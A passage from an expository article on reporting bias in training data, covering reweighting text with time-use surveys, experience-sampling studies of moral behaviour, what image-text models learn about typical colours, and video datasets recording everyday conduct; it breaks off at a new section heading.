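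The fourth step is simple if the survey reports activities separately for each age group, because one can then compute a weight for every combination of activity and age. If it reports only the totals for each activity and each age group, the usual method is raking, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals at a time and repeats until all of them fit. Suppose that, of 100 passages, people under 50 wrote 40 about work and 30 about other things, and older people wrote 10 about work and 20 about other things. The targets are 20% about work and half from each age group. Matching the activities multiplies the weights of the work passages by 0.4 and the others by 1.6, which leaves the younger group with 64% of the total. Matching the ages then lowers the share about work to 18%. Matching the activities again restores it to 20% and leaves each age group within half a percentage point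 of its target.

Raking preserves the association between age and topic in the original text. If younger people write about work more readily than older people who work just as much, the raked text will still make younger people look more devoted to their jobs.

### A worked example

The diary averages below come from *XChoice*, which divided the 1,440 minutes of the day into four classes. The text shares are invented for illustration.

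| Activity | Minutes a day | Target share | Text share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 247 | 17.2% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Leisure | 266 | 18.5% | 35% | 0.53 |
| Sleep and personal care | 578 | 40.1% | 5% | 8.0 |
| Other activities | 349 | 24.2% | 15% | 1.6 |

After weighting, the shares match the diaries exactly, but a passage about sleep counts 21 times as much as one about work. Any oddity in the few sleep passages therefore has a large effect. Survey statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size:

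effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a million passages, the formula gives about 265,000, so an average over the weighted passages is roughly as precise as an average over 265,000 equally weighted ones. The formula was made for survey averages and is only a rough guide for a language model, but the same problem arises. The model would train on the same 50,000 sleep passages eight times as often, learn less from each repetition, and might start to memorise them.

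Capping the weights reduces this loss of effective sample size. If no weight may exceed 4, and the other three classes grow in proportion to bring the total back to 100%, the effective sample rises to 56%. But sleep and personal care then make up only 20% of the weighted text, half of their real share. No formula gives the right cap for every purpose, so it is sensible to try several and report the effective sample for each, along with how far the shares still are from the target.

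The weights also depend on the reference population. *XChoice* used only the 4,307 respondents with recorded earnings, about half of its original sample. For everyone aged 15 or over, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 3.32 hours of work and related activities, or 199 minutes. With that target, the weight for work would be 0.31.

Even for employees, 247 minutes looks low. By the bureau's figures for 2025, employed people work about 306 minutes on an average day if weekdays count for five days in seven, but about 243 if weekdays and weekends count equally, as in the raw sample. *XChoice* may therefore have averaged the diaries without the survey's weights. With 306 minutes, the weight for work would be 0.47, so anyone borrowing a published average should check whom it describes and how it was weighted.

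### What weights leave unchanged

Reweighting cannot restore an activity that no passage mentions, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a similar problem in 2025, when a government shutdown stopped all interviews for six weeks. It gave more weight to diaries from November 12 to December 30 to represent the whole quarter. This works only if people spent the missing weeks in much the same way as the weeks the diaries cover, and the bureau says it cannot quantify the effect.

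Weighting also leaves reporting bias within a class uncorrected. Suppose 80% of the passages about sleep describe sleeping badly. In the worked example, bad nights would take up 4% of the original text and good nights 1%. After weighting, those shares would rise to about 32% and 8%. Sleep's share of the text would then reflect its share of the day, but bad nights would still outnumber good ones by four to one, and descriptions of insomnia would be eight times as common as before. The survey can't correct this because its figure for sleep includes "spells of sleeplessness".

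Dividing the text into finer classes would help only if the reference distribution used the same classes. Text about social life can be severely distorted within a class. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. It found that 44% of the posts involved a transgression in a relationship and 9% involved a broken promise. A developer who gave such posts more weight because people spend a lot of time with friends and family would mostly be adding accounts of quarrels.

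Minutes are also the wrong unit for many questions. In the 2025 survey, people spent an average of 3.03 hours a day working and 0.30 hours buying goods, a ratio of ten to one. But 40% of people worked on an average day and 35% bought something, so the two activities are almost equally common when measured by daily participation. For a norm such as paying before leaving a shop, the number of shopping trips matters, not their length. Participation rates are a better estimate of that number than minutes are, although they count one person's visits to three shops in a day as one.

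Above all, time-use diaries don't record whether people followed norms. A diary may show that somebody spent 40 minutes shopping, but not whether they paid, waited their turn or returned the trolley. Reweighting by time use can therefore make shopping as common in the text as it is in life without changing the proportion of shoppers in the text who steal.

### Counting moral acts as they happen

Experience sampling comes closer to measuring conduct. Researchers send people short surveys during the day about what has just happened, so people have less time to forget dull events. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour,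 or none of these.

Of 13,240 responses, 15.3% reported a moral act and 13.6% an immoral one. People more often reported doing or receiving something moral than something immoral, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about immoral acts as about moral ones. This is reporting bias in conversation and other second-hand channels. People's reluctance to admit their own misdeeds may explain some of the difference, but it would not explain why they also reported being treated well more often than badly.

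Second-hand reports can differ even between groups that behave alike. Religious participants reported committing moral and immoral acts about as often as nonreligious participants did, but they heard about fewer immoral acts. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the two groups may choose different sources.

The study measures how often people notice something morally remarkable, so 15.3% and 13.6% are a poor basis for a reference distribution in which 53% of conduct is moral. The remaining 71% of responses, in which people reported neither a moral nor an immoral act, must include a great deal of routine norm-following. Someone who paid for lunch and stopped at a red light would probably not describe either as a moral act. The rate at which people keep norms could therefore be far higher than 53%.

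Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, looked only at violations and what people did about them. For two weeks, 257 Dutch adults answered a survey every evening about behaviour they considered wrong, whether it affected them or someone else. They reported at least one violation in 1,236 of 2,888 surveys, or 43%. This figure is higher than Hofmann and colleagues' 13.6% partly because it covers a whole day instead of an hour.

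In 44% of cases, people had told somebody else about the violation while the offender was absent. This is a rare direct measurement of something like a mention probability, and it is close to the 50% assumed for broken norms in the earlier example. However, it applies to conversation, and it probably overstates the rate for minor violations, because people who had seen several were asked to describe the most important one, and they gossiped more about violations they considered more wrong. Molho and colleagues did not ask how often people mention proper behavior, so the study provides only one of the two probabilities that a mention model needs.

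Repeated questions about morality may also lead people to notice more of it. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, raised this objection to the 2014 study and compared people's impressions with recordings. Americans estimated that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality. A phone app recorded short snippets of 542 other people's days, and annotators found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 transcripts, using a broad definition that counted telling someone "I love you" as an expression of care. A classifier applied to 111,886 private Facebook posts found moral content in 2.2%.

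These results show that people's impressions of moral talk are a poor guide to its frequency. Hofmann and colleagues' participants could still have done the acts they reported, because people do many things without talking about them. The recordings came from convenience samples, including cancer patients and their partners and people who had recently separated. The most useful result for correcting text may be that private posts contained less moral content than speech. Text from a forum for moral disputes would need very different weights from text on a private Facebook page, even though both are online.

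### Where researchers have used survey data

So far, researchers have used time-use surveys more often to choose activities than to weight them. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,000 simulated activities for testing household robots. They gathered about 2,000 candidates from time-use surveys and WikiHow, a website of practical instructions, then asked 1,461 people how much they would like a robot to do each one. The final set combined the 909 highest-scoring activities with 91 from an earlier benchmark.

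Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored among the highest, and playing games among the lowest. Americans spend more than five hours a day on leisure and about half an hour on housework, so this set deliberately differs a lot from how people spend their time. The surveys improved coverage by listing chores that researchers might not have thought of.

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) was designed to test AI assistants on the personal tasks that matter most to consumers. The researchers took their list of activities from the American survey and an international collection of diaries, but decided against weighting the activities by time spent, for two reasons. Some brief or rare tasks, such as preparing a tax return or choosing health insurance, have large consequences. And an assistant can do little to help with some of the longest activities, such as sleeping and eating.

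Yang and colleagues instead asked people how much they would have paid over a year for a perfect digital assistant's help with each activity. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, 1,826 passed all the attention and comprehension checks. To limit the effect of extreme answers, the researchers lowered any amount above the 95th percentile to that percentile, which works much like capping weights. They then planned the number of tasks in each category in proportion to the average amount.

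The resulting weights are very different from a time-use distribution. Eating and drinking take 1.2 hours of an average day, but people would pay only about $13 a year for help with them. Household activities and services take about 2 hours by the American survey's definition, and people would pay about $1,800 a year for help with those. These weights are a reasonable target for a test of usefulness, but a model trained on text weighted this way would learn a very distorted picture of how people spend their days.

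The closest match to the procedure described above is a study of phone locations, *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (Girardini, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It used location records for about 760,000 phone users in Phoenix, Boston and New York. Such records over-represent some kinds of people and days. The researchers divided one day per user into 48 half-hour slots, each marked as home, work, another known place or unspecified, and did the same with diaries from the American survey. They then grouped the diaries into four typical daily patterns and matched each phone user to one of them.

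Each user's weight had two main factors. The first was the census share of the user's age and income group divided by the group's share of the phone sample. The second was the share of the group's diaries that showed the user's daily pattern divided by the share of the group's phone users who showed it. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 5% of the sample, the first factor is 2. If a pattern appears in 30% of that group's diaries but among 60% of its phone users, the second factor is 0.5, and the two cancel out. Users whose day resembled none of the patterns got a weight of zero.

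The weights reduced the average distance between the phone data and the diaries by 9.7%. The reduction was 14.8% for time spent in each kind of place and 0.7% for movements between places, which is within the margin of error. The distance also fell by 17% for the overall shape of people's daily trips, a measure not used in the weighting. These gains are consistent but modest. The weighted data match the four patterns exactly, but most of the difference in the details remains, just as reweighted text would still contain too many bad nights.

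Adjusting for age and income alone seems not to have helped. The full weights improved on the purely demographic ones by 10.4%, slightly more than they improved on the unweighted data. A training corpus balanced by its writers' demographics might likewise still misrepresent what people do.

Even modest corrections can change later results. In New York, the weights raised the estimated number of pre-pandemic encounters at businesses by 24%. But some of the reference data were sparse. Phoenix had about 2,000 diaries for 64 combinations of age, income and daily pattern, an average of about 31 each. When Girardini and colleagues tested the weights on behaviour in Phoenix during the pandemic, they had only 51 new diaries and could not tell whether the weights still helped.

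No published study appears to have trained a language model on text reweighted to match time use. The closest work is a much simpler model trained directly on time-use diaries. *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences* (Dube, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses 252,808 American diaries to generate realistic days for forecasting household electricity demand. The model represents each day in ten-minute steps, using 14 activity categories, and applies the survey's weights in both training and testing. It can learn that people often go from sleeping to washing between 5 and 10 a.m., which few of them would mention in ordinary writing. But it learns only the order and length of activities, not how people behave while shopping or at work.

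Developers already choose how much of each kind of text to train on, so a first test on language models would not need new training methods. It could compare two small models trained on the same amount of text, one with the text reweighted and one without, by asking both how people spend their time and how well people usually sleep. Reweighting should improve the answers about time use, but there is no reason to expect better answers about sleep quality unless the weights also separate good nights from bad ones.

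## Learning typical properties from images

A writer can leave out the colour of a banana, but a colour photograph shows it even when the caption says only "a banana on a plate". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A program that relied on those word counts would get the usual colour wrong, while one that counted the colours of bananas in photographs would probably get it right.

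### How a model connects pictures and words

CLIP, an influential early model of images and text, consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and caption match and further apart when they don't. Suppose some captions mention yellow scooters and others mention bananas without giving a colour. The model learns what yellow looks like from the first group and what bananas look like from the second. The lists for "banana" and "yellow" then end up close together, even if no caption contains both words.

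This works because yellow looks much the same on a scooter as on a banana. In their study of image–text models, Kamath and colleagues point out that a word like "before" has no consistent appearance, since the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Colour words are also common in captions. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large collection of web images. Colour is therefore one of the easiest omitted facts to recover, so success with it is weak evidence that images can supply harder ones.

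Developers can teach a language model the typical properties of things by training it jointly on images and text. Many current systems convert each picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside words. Distillation, in which a text-only model learns to imitate the outputs of a model trained with images, takes less computation. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and retrieve or generate pictures when somebody asks a question.

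### The colours of 521 objects

To measure the bias, Paik and colleagues needed a reference distribution that did not come from text. They tried counting colours in photographs, but varied lighting and errors in separating objects from their backgrounds meant that people would have had to check the results. They asked people directly instead:

1. They took the objects labelled in Open Images, a large photograph collection, and dropped those that Wikipedia mentions fewer than 25 times.
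2. From the remaining 687, they removed people, transparent things such as windows, broad categories such as food and names longer than two words. This left 521.
3. Online workers saw each object's name and rated, from 1 to 5, how often it comes in each of 11 basic colours. Dividing by the total turned the ratings into shares.
4. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected any worker who did not make it more than half green.
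5. A clustering program sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be any colour, such as shirts.

Writers mention an object's colour less often when it is more predictable. In Google Books, a colour word came just before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7% for objects that come in a few colours and 20.3% for those that can be any colour.

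The text-only models completed sentences such as "Most apples are". For single-colour objects, the best versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT picked the most typical colour 34% to 43% of the time, no better than the 44% from counting phrases in the books. Their colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the book counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings.

CLIP can't complete sentences, so Paik and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict colours from each model's internal representation of an object's name. They then tested it on new objects. The table shows the average correlation with people's ratings and, in the last column, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better. Unlike the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when an estimate is zero.

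| Model | Correlation, 13 training objects | Correlation, 311 training objects | Divergence, 311 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text only) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.123 |
| CLIP (images and text) | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.065 |

With 311 training objects, CLIP's divergence was about half that of the best text-only model, even though it saw only words during the test.

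For base rates, the dataset's ranking of colours is more reliable than its percentages. It lists carrots as 80% orange and lemons as 73% yellow, and both figures seem too low. The rating scale probably caused this. A worker's lowest rating is a fifth of the highest, so any worker who selects a colour found in one carrot in a thousand gives it far too large a share, and workers selected 6.2 colours per object on average.

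### Pictures or captions?

CLIP's advantage might have come from training on captions, which describe visible things more often than other text does. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation and extended the comparison to shape, material, size and which objects appear together.

They took most of their reference data from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and their attributes. For each kind of object, they counted how often annotators had given it each colour, shape or material. For size, they sorted nouns by hand into five categories, from tiny to huge. Annotators leave things out too, and single-colour objects had far fewer colour labels than the others. The labels were still much closer to people's judgments than text was. Colour rankings based on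 the labels had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings from Paik and colleagues, compared with 0.33 for rankings from Wikipedia. For single-colour objects, the most common label was the right colour 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia.

Both sources led to some odd errors. In Wikipedia, the most common colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. In Visual Genome, mice were usually black, because most of the mice in the photographs were computer mice.

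The researchers mainly compared BERT with Oscar, which extends BERT with training on images and captions. They also distilled Oscar into BERT by training BERT on the captions alone to reproduce Oscar's predictions. The table shows how often each model's first answer matched the most common label, after the researchers used training examples to find the best prompt.

| Property | BERT | Oscar | BERT distilled from Oscar |
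|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47% | 68% | 65% |
| Shape | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Material | 45% | 66% | 66% |

Distillation kept nearly all of the benefit. Image training made almost no difference for size. The prompt mattered as much as the images, since BERT got only 7% of shapes right before tuning. Some of the gain from tuning may come from learning which shapes are common in the dataset.

To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions, Zhang and colleagues trained another BERT from scratch on Oscar's captions alone. It matched people's colour ratings better than ordinary BERT but not as well as Oscar, so both the captions and the pictures helped. A developer who can't train on images could therefore get part of the benefit by adding captions to the training text.

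All the models, including those trained with images, still matched Wikipedia's colour rankings more closely than people's, although the gap was largest for BERT. Like Paik and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also cite lower correlations on single-colour objects as a sign of reporting bias. This evidence is weaker because, if snow is almost always white, the order of the other colours is mostly noise, which would lower the correlation even for an unbiased model.

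### What enough text can teach

Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models were no better at this. The largest they tested were small by later standards, and Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with text-only models of up to 540 billion parameters. Given five examples, Google's PaLM chose the most typical colour for 65% of the 521 objects, whereas counting phrases in books identified it for 36%. On single-colour objects, PaLM scored 81% and GPT-3 scored 82%. These figures may be too low, because only one of the ten PaLM errors the researchers examined was clearly wrong (red picnic baskets), while others, such as yellow mangoes, were debatable.

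As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts slipped from 0.62 to 0.60, so the larger models were not just matching phrase counts more closely. This may be because large models learn what words like "most" imply. Writers may mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, but they would seldom write that most bananas are green. When the researchers replaced "most" with "some" in the question, GPT-3's score without examples fell from 56% to 27%.

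A model with enough text does not need images to learn typical colours. PaLM's average correlation is about 0.61, calculated in the same way as CLIP's 0.64. The comparison is rough, because CLIP had a classifier trained on 311 objects and PaLM had five examples, but it suggests that images are an efficient source of this knowledge and not the only one.

More recent studies also find modest benefits from image training when the questions are in words. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Four models with added image training scored on average only 2.3 points higher than their counterparts without it. The best of the 30 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Colour was among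 the easier visual topics, and the models did worst on questions about rotating symbols or positioning the body. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) studied models' knowledge of categories, such as which things are animals. Image training often helped models answer questions about categories but left their underlying knowledge much the same. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that text describing the visual world helps prepare a language model for visual tasks, but the benefit levels off quickly as developers add more such text.

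Language can even convey how people associate concepts with fine shades of colour. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colours are associated with concepts ranging from carrots to justice. Its ratings were closer to people's than those of earlier programs that estimated such associations from images. The researchers gave the colours as the numerical codes used in web pages, and they suggest that models learn the associations from pages where these codes occur near ordinary prose. However, the ratings measure association rather than how often things have a given colour, which cannot be counted for an abstract concept such as justice.

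### Adding pictures to a question

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a language model can give it pictures when it answers a question. Yariv, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *LaMI*, use an image generator to draw several pictures from the text of the question. A small added network combines each picture with the language model's processing to predict the next word. The system then averages these predictions with the text-only one, giving more weight to pictures that match the question well. When asked the colour of an emperor penguin's belly, Llama 3 answered "yellow" without the pictures and "white" with them.

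The table compares this method with joint training, starting from the same version of Llama 3.

| Version | Visual common sense | Other common sense | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 53.0 | 71.6 | 59.2 |
| Joint training (LLaVA-NeXT) | 56.5 | 70.8 | 54.8 |
| Generated pictures (LaMI) | 55.6 | 71.7 | 60.9 |

Joint training helped slightly more with visual questions but made reading comprehension worse. Generating pictures didn't harm reading comprehension, but it was slow. With a smaller model, it raised the time per word from about 20 to 389 milliseconds. Using the same time to generate extra text answers and choose the most probable one gave about half the improvement on visual questions, so the improvement came partly from the pictures.

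Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, train a model on hundreds of thousands of questions paired with pictures, then generate or retrieve a picture for each new question. They report that models with under a billion parameters beat GPT-4 on tests of common sense. They present the method as a remedy for reporting bias, but they describe the bias as text neglecting less common knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of the problem with bananas. Their tests also don't measure frequencies.

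Generated pictures are also partly circular as evidence, because the generator learned from captioned images. It may draw nearly every banana yellow, which shows the correct typical colour but too few green bananas. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes trouble getting an image generator to produce things like animals with an unusual number of legs. This is consistent with a bias towards familiar images, although some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or badly drawn.

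Retrieved photographs avoid this, but an unusual one can mislead the model. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions such as what colour most strawberries are. The models were right 84% to 87% of the time when shown a picture of an ordinary example. When shown one in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, they were right only 38% to 47% of the time, although the question was still about most strawberries. Using several pictures, as LaMI does, should reduce this risk.

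### When the typical answer is wrong

Models can also make the opposite mistake and report what is typical when a picture shows something else. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, counted correctly in 91.6% of the ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They were especially likely to do this when a part was missing.

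The researchers first tested the models with reasoning off. When they retested four of them with reasoning on, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures were unrealistic helped about as much. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026), Lin, Su and colleagues reported a similar gap on a wider range of strange scenes, where the best model scored about 60% and people scored 96%.

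These results point to a risk of overcorrecting for reporting bias. Current models have learned that rabbits have two ears, but they can wrongly apply such knowledge to exceptions. A system that made the same error in social situations might infer that a customer had paid because customers usually do.

### What photographs leave out

Photographs show colour, shape, some materials and which things appear together. They seldom show why somebody is doing something or whether they have permission. A picture of a man wheeling a bicycle out of a yard looks the same whether he owns it, has borrowed it or is stealing it. A photograph also captures only one moment, so it can't show how often something happens. A photograph of the littered garage floor in the study by Cialdini and colleagues would show the dropped handbills but not the drivers who took theirs home.

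Photographers also choose what to show, and publishers and search engines then select from those pictures, so images have their own version of mention probability. People photograph weddings far more readily than trips to work. Lin and colleagues note that settings are selective too, since natural photographs of camels usually show them in deserts.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, measured how online images distort gender balance. They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour", and had people record the gender of the faces. For the 685 occupations with matching official American figures, they scored gender balance from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The average was 0.08 in the official figures and 0.15 in the images, equivalent to about 54% and 58% men. News text scored close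 to zero, but that score measures associations between words, not a share of people. Across all the categories, images were also more strongly skewed than text, both towards men and towards women, so replacing text with images can make some estimates worse.

Background objects in a photograph are probably a better guide to what is typical than its subject, because they had less influence on the decision to take the photograph. People don't usually photograph a wedding for the colour of the guests' shoes, for example. But a collection with too many weddings will still contain too many formal black shoes, so anyone estimating base rates from images has to check which occasions the images show.

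## Recording everyday behaviour on video

Unlike a photograph, a video can show what somebody did next, and enough video can show how often people do it. But most video that is easy to collect comes from people who wanted an audience. When Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (*Hollywood in Homes*, 2016) searched YouTube for acts such as drinking from a cup and opening a refrigerator, they got entertaining, often atypical clips. They explained that people have no reason to upload boring videos because nobody watches them. Ignat, Burdick and colleagues (*Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs*, 2019) note that a search for "drinking tea" mostly finds unusual videos, such as dogs or birds drinking tea.

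Ordinary acts are hard to find even when they are online, because people label videos by what is interesting in them. Plenty of videos must show somebody opening a microwave, but as Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, point out, there is little reason to tag them that way. One photograph collection had only 22 pictures of people using microwaves, although its makers had searched for them. For published video, the mention probability is therefore a product of three chances:

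P(found) = P(filmed) × P(published, if filmed) × P(labelled, if published)

This bias carries over to models. Fouhey and colleagues tested a program that had learned to recognise places from 1.8 million labelled photographs. On similar photographs, the right answer was among its top five guesses 85% of the time. On frames from videos of people at home, the figure fell to 43%, and the program often mistook kitchens for laboratories or ice cream parlours. People easily agreed on what the rooms were. The training photographs mostly showed made beds and clear counters from a distance, so the program did worst on close views of rooms in use.

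### Four ways to film ordinary life

Researchers have tried four ways round the problem, each with its own distortions.

| Method | What it captures | Main cost | Effect of being filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted scripts | Chosen household actions in many homes | Paying for every clip | People perform everything |
| Routine vlogs | Ordinary handling of objects | Sorting out irrelevant footage | People present an ideal day |
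| Wearable cameras | Long stretches of the wearer's day | Recruiting wearers and labelling | Wearers choose when to film |
| Fixed cameras | How people in one place treat each other | Fieldwork and coding by hand | Probably small for trivial acts |

Sigurdsson and colleagues chose acting. They built their collection, Charades, in five steps:

1. **Choose a vocabulary.** They looked at which nouns and verbs occur in 15 kinds of room in 549 film scripts, and picked 40 objects and 30 actions.
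2. **Write scripts.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw one room, five random objects and five random actions. They used two of the objects and two of the actions in a short paragraph about one or two people doing something realistic and commonplace at home.
3. **Film them.** Workers acted out the scripts in their own homes, in videos of about 30 seconds.
4. **Check them.** Another worker watched each video and had to pick its script from a line-up.
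5. **Label them.** Other workers described what they saw, confirmed which of 157 actions occurred, and marked when each one started and stopped.

This produced 9,848 videos by 267 people on three continents. In a pilot, nobody took the job until the pay reached $3 a video. Bonuses for new and returning workers later allowed the basic payment to drop to $1. Basic payments made up 65% of the total, so each video cost about $1.50 and the whole collection cost roughly $15,000 before labelling.

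The project was meant to escape the bias of entertainment, but it drew its vocabulary from films, so an activity that films skip had little chance of becoming a prompt. The random prompts also removed most of the information about how often people do things, since each action appeared in one task out of six whether people do it hourly or once a year. Sigurdsson and colleagues note that words in the collection are spread fairly evenly, whereas in the real world a few things are very common and most are rare.

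The order of actions may be more informative. People who opened a window had often just stood up, and often looked out afterwards. Sigurdsson and colleagues argue that such patterns reflect human behaviour because the writers were imagining a boring, realistic scene. The patterns are therefore evidence of what people imagine to be ordinary, which may leave out things they do without noticing. Acting is even less useful for measuring how many people follow a norm, because an actor gives up nothing by waiting in a pretend queue.

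### Looking for routines instead of actions

Fouhey and colleagues avoided acting by searching for lifestyle vlogs, in which people show their daily lives and incidentally record ordinary acts. The videos have titles like "Daily Cleaning Routine!" The researchers' 823 searches found about 216,000 videos, of which 23% were suitable. Software picked out promising videos and cut them into clips, and workers removed the clips in which nobody touched anything. The remaining 114,000 clips came from about 10,700 uploaders and last more than 14 days in total. They include 296 clips of people handling microwaves, although the researchers never searched for microwaves.

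Vloggers also have an audience, and Fouhey and colleagues accept that the routines in the videos are partly aspirational. Somebody who gets up at seven for a black coffee on camera may not do so on other days. They argue that the person still pours the coffee realistically. This is reasonable, but vlogs can then show how people do something without showing how often they do it. For instance, the collection has especially many clips of beds because so many of the videos start in the morning.

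Ignat and colleagues used vlogs to compare what people say with what they do. Software extracted 14,769 possible actions from the narration of 177 videos on ten channels, and workers judged that 4,340 of these (29%) were visible on screen. Many of the others were fragments such as "found it helpful if you" rather than actions. A mention probability would instead be the share of all visible actions that the vlogger mentioned. Vlogs like these could supply that figure, but it would be too high for ordinary speech because the researchers chose channels whose vloggers describe their actions in great detail.

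### Wearing a camera

A camera worn on the head keeps recording when nothing interesting happens. The best-known collection of such footage is *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), which has 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries. The researchers used the American time-use survey as a guide to which activities to cover. They then recruited people whose lives would include those activities and let them decide what to do, usually recording for one to ten hours at a time. For some social footage, however, they asked people to play games or do similar activities.

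The survey guided which activities Ego4D covered but not how much of each was recorded, so the hours of cooking in the dataset are not an estimate of how much people cook. Grauman and colleagues list several reasons why the proportions would be wrong. Some teams sought out people with visually interesting jobs, such as bakers and carpenters. Most camera wearers lived in cities or college towns, and the pandemic kept many of them at home. Batteries could not last all day, so people tended to film the more active parts of the day. Labelling the videos took more than 250,000 hours of work, or about 68 hours for every hour of video.

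Later projects have chosen activities in different ways:

- *EgoLife* (2025) recorded several people's daily activities continuously over several days, for more than 40 hours.
- *TeleEgo* (2025) had people wear a camera for three days but gave them scenarios to follow, such as shopping or playing cards.
- *EgoMonth* (2026) covers a month and sorted the activities into categories after observing them. Its list includes waiting for buses, taking elevators and opening windows, which few people would think to request.
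- Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026), in *HubEgo-100K*, collected 10,124 hours from 12,227 people to train robots. Contributors filmed a named task during their own work, and 83% of the footage comes from workplaces.

The last of these is by far the largest but the least suitable for estimating base rates. Amirian and colleagues cut whatever was not part of the named task, dropped recordings in which the hands were mostly out of view, and rebalanced the hours so that no task dominated. These choices are sensible for teaching a robot to use its hands, but they remove the waiting, wandering and chatting that make up much of a working day.

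### Counting small acts of help

To measure how often people follow a norm, researchers must count the occasions when people could have broken it. They can do this with small requests, such as asking for a knife in the kitchen, because the next few seconds usually show whether the person gets it. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) counted such requests among speakers of eight languages on five continents, including English, Polish, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia.

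They used recordings of people cooking, eating, doing housework or talking. Nobody had given these people a task, and the researcher was mostly absent. In about 41 hours of video showing 363 people, they found 1,100 occasions on which somebody asked for immediate help or visibly needed it, one every 2.3 minutes. They classified the final response in 950 of these:

| Response | Occasions | Share |
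|---|---|---|
| Helped | 752 | 79% |
| Refused | 90 | 9% |
| Ignored the request | 108 | 11% |

The other 150 included unclear outcomes and less common responses, such as passing the request to someone else. Even if nobody had helped in any of them, the rate of help would be 68%. People helped family members about as readily as others they knew. The largest cultural difference was that Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average.

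The study also shows how reporting bias can begin before anyone writes anything down. Of the 75 refusals the researchers could code for speech, 73 involved words, while in most of the languages people usually helped without saying anything. A transcript of the same scenes would therefore include nearly every refusal but leave out much of the help, which is a good reason to count from video instead of speech. Questionnaires are not a safe substitute, since *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, another study based on recordings, warns that they often do not reliably reflect behaviour.

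The 79% applies to small favours among people who know each other. Rossi and colleagues left out requests involving children, service encounters and formal meetings, and the recordings did not cover strangers. They report no sign that people changed their behaviour for the camera, partly because the researchers had long-standing relationships in the communities. Fieldworkers can judge this only by impression, because unfilmed requests leave no record for comparison. It is plausible that people behaved as usual when asked to pass a knife, since few would bother to act better over something so small, but it would be much less plausible if they were filmed paying taxes or returning a lost wallet.

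### Can models judge norms from video?

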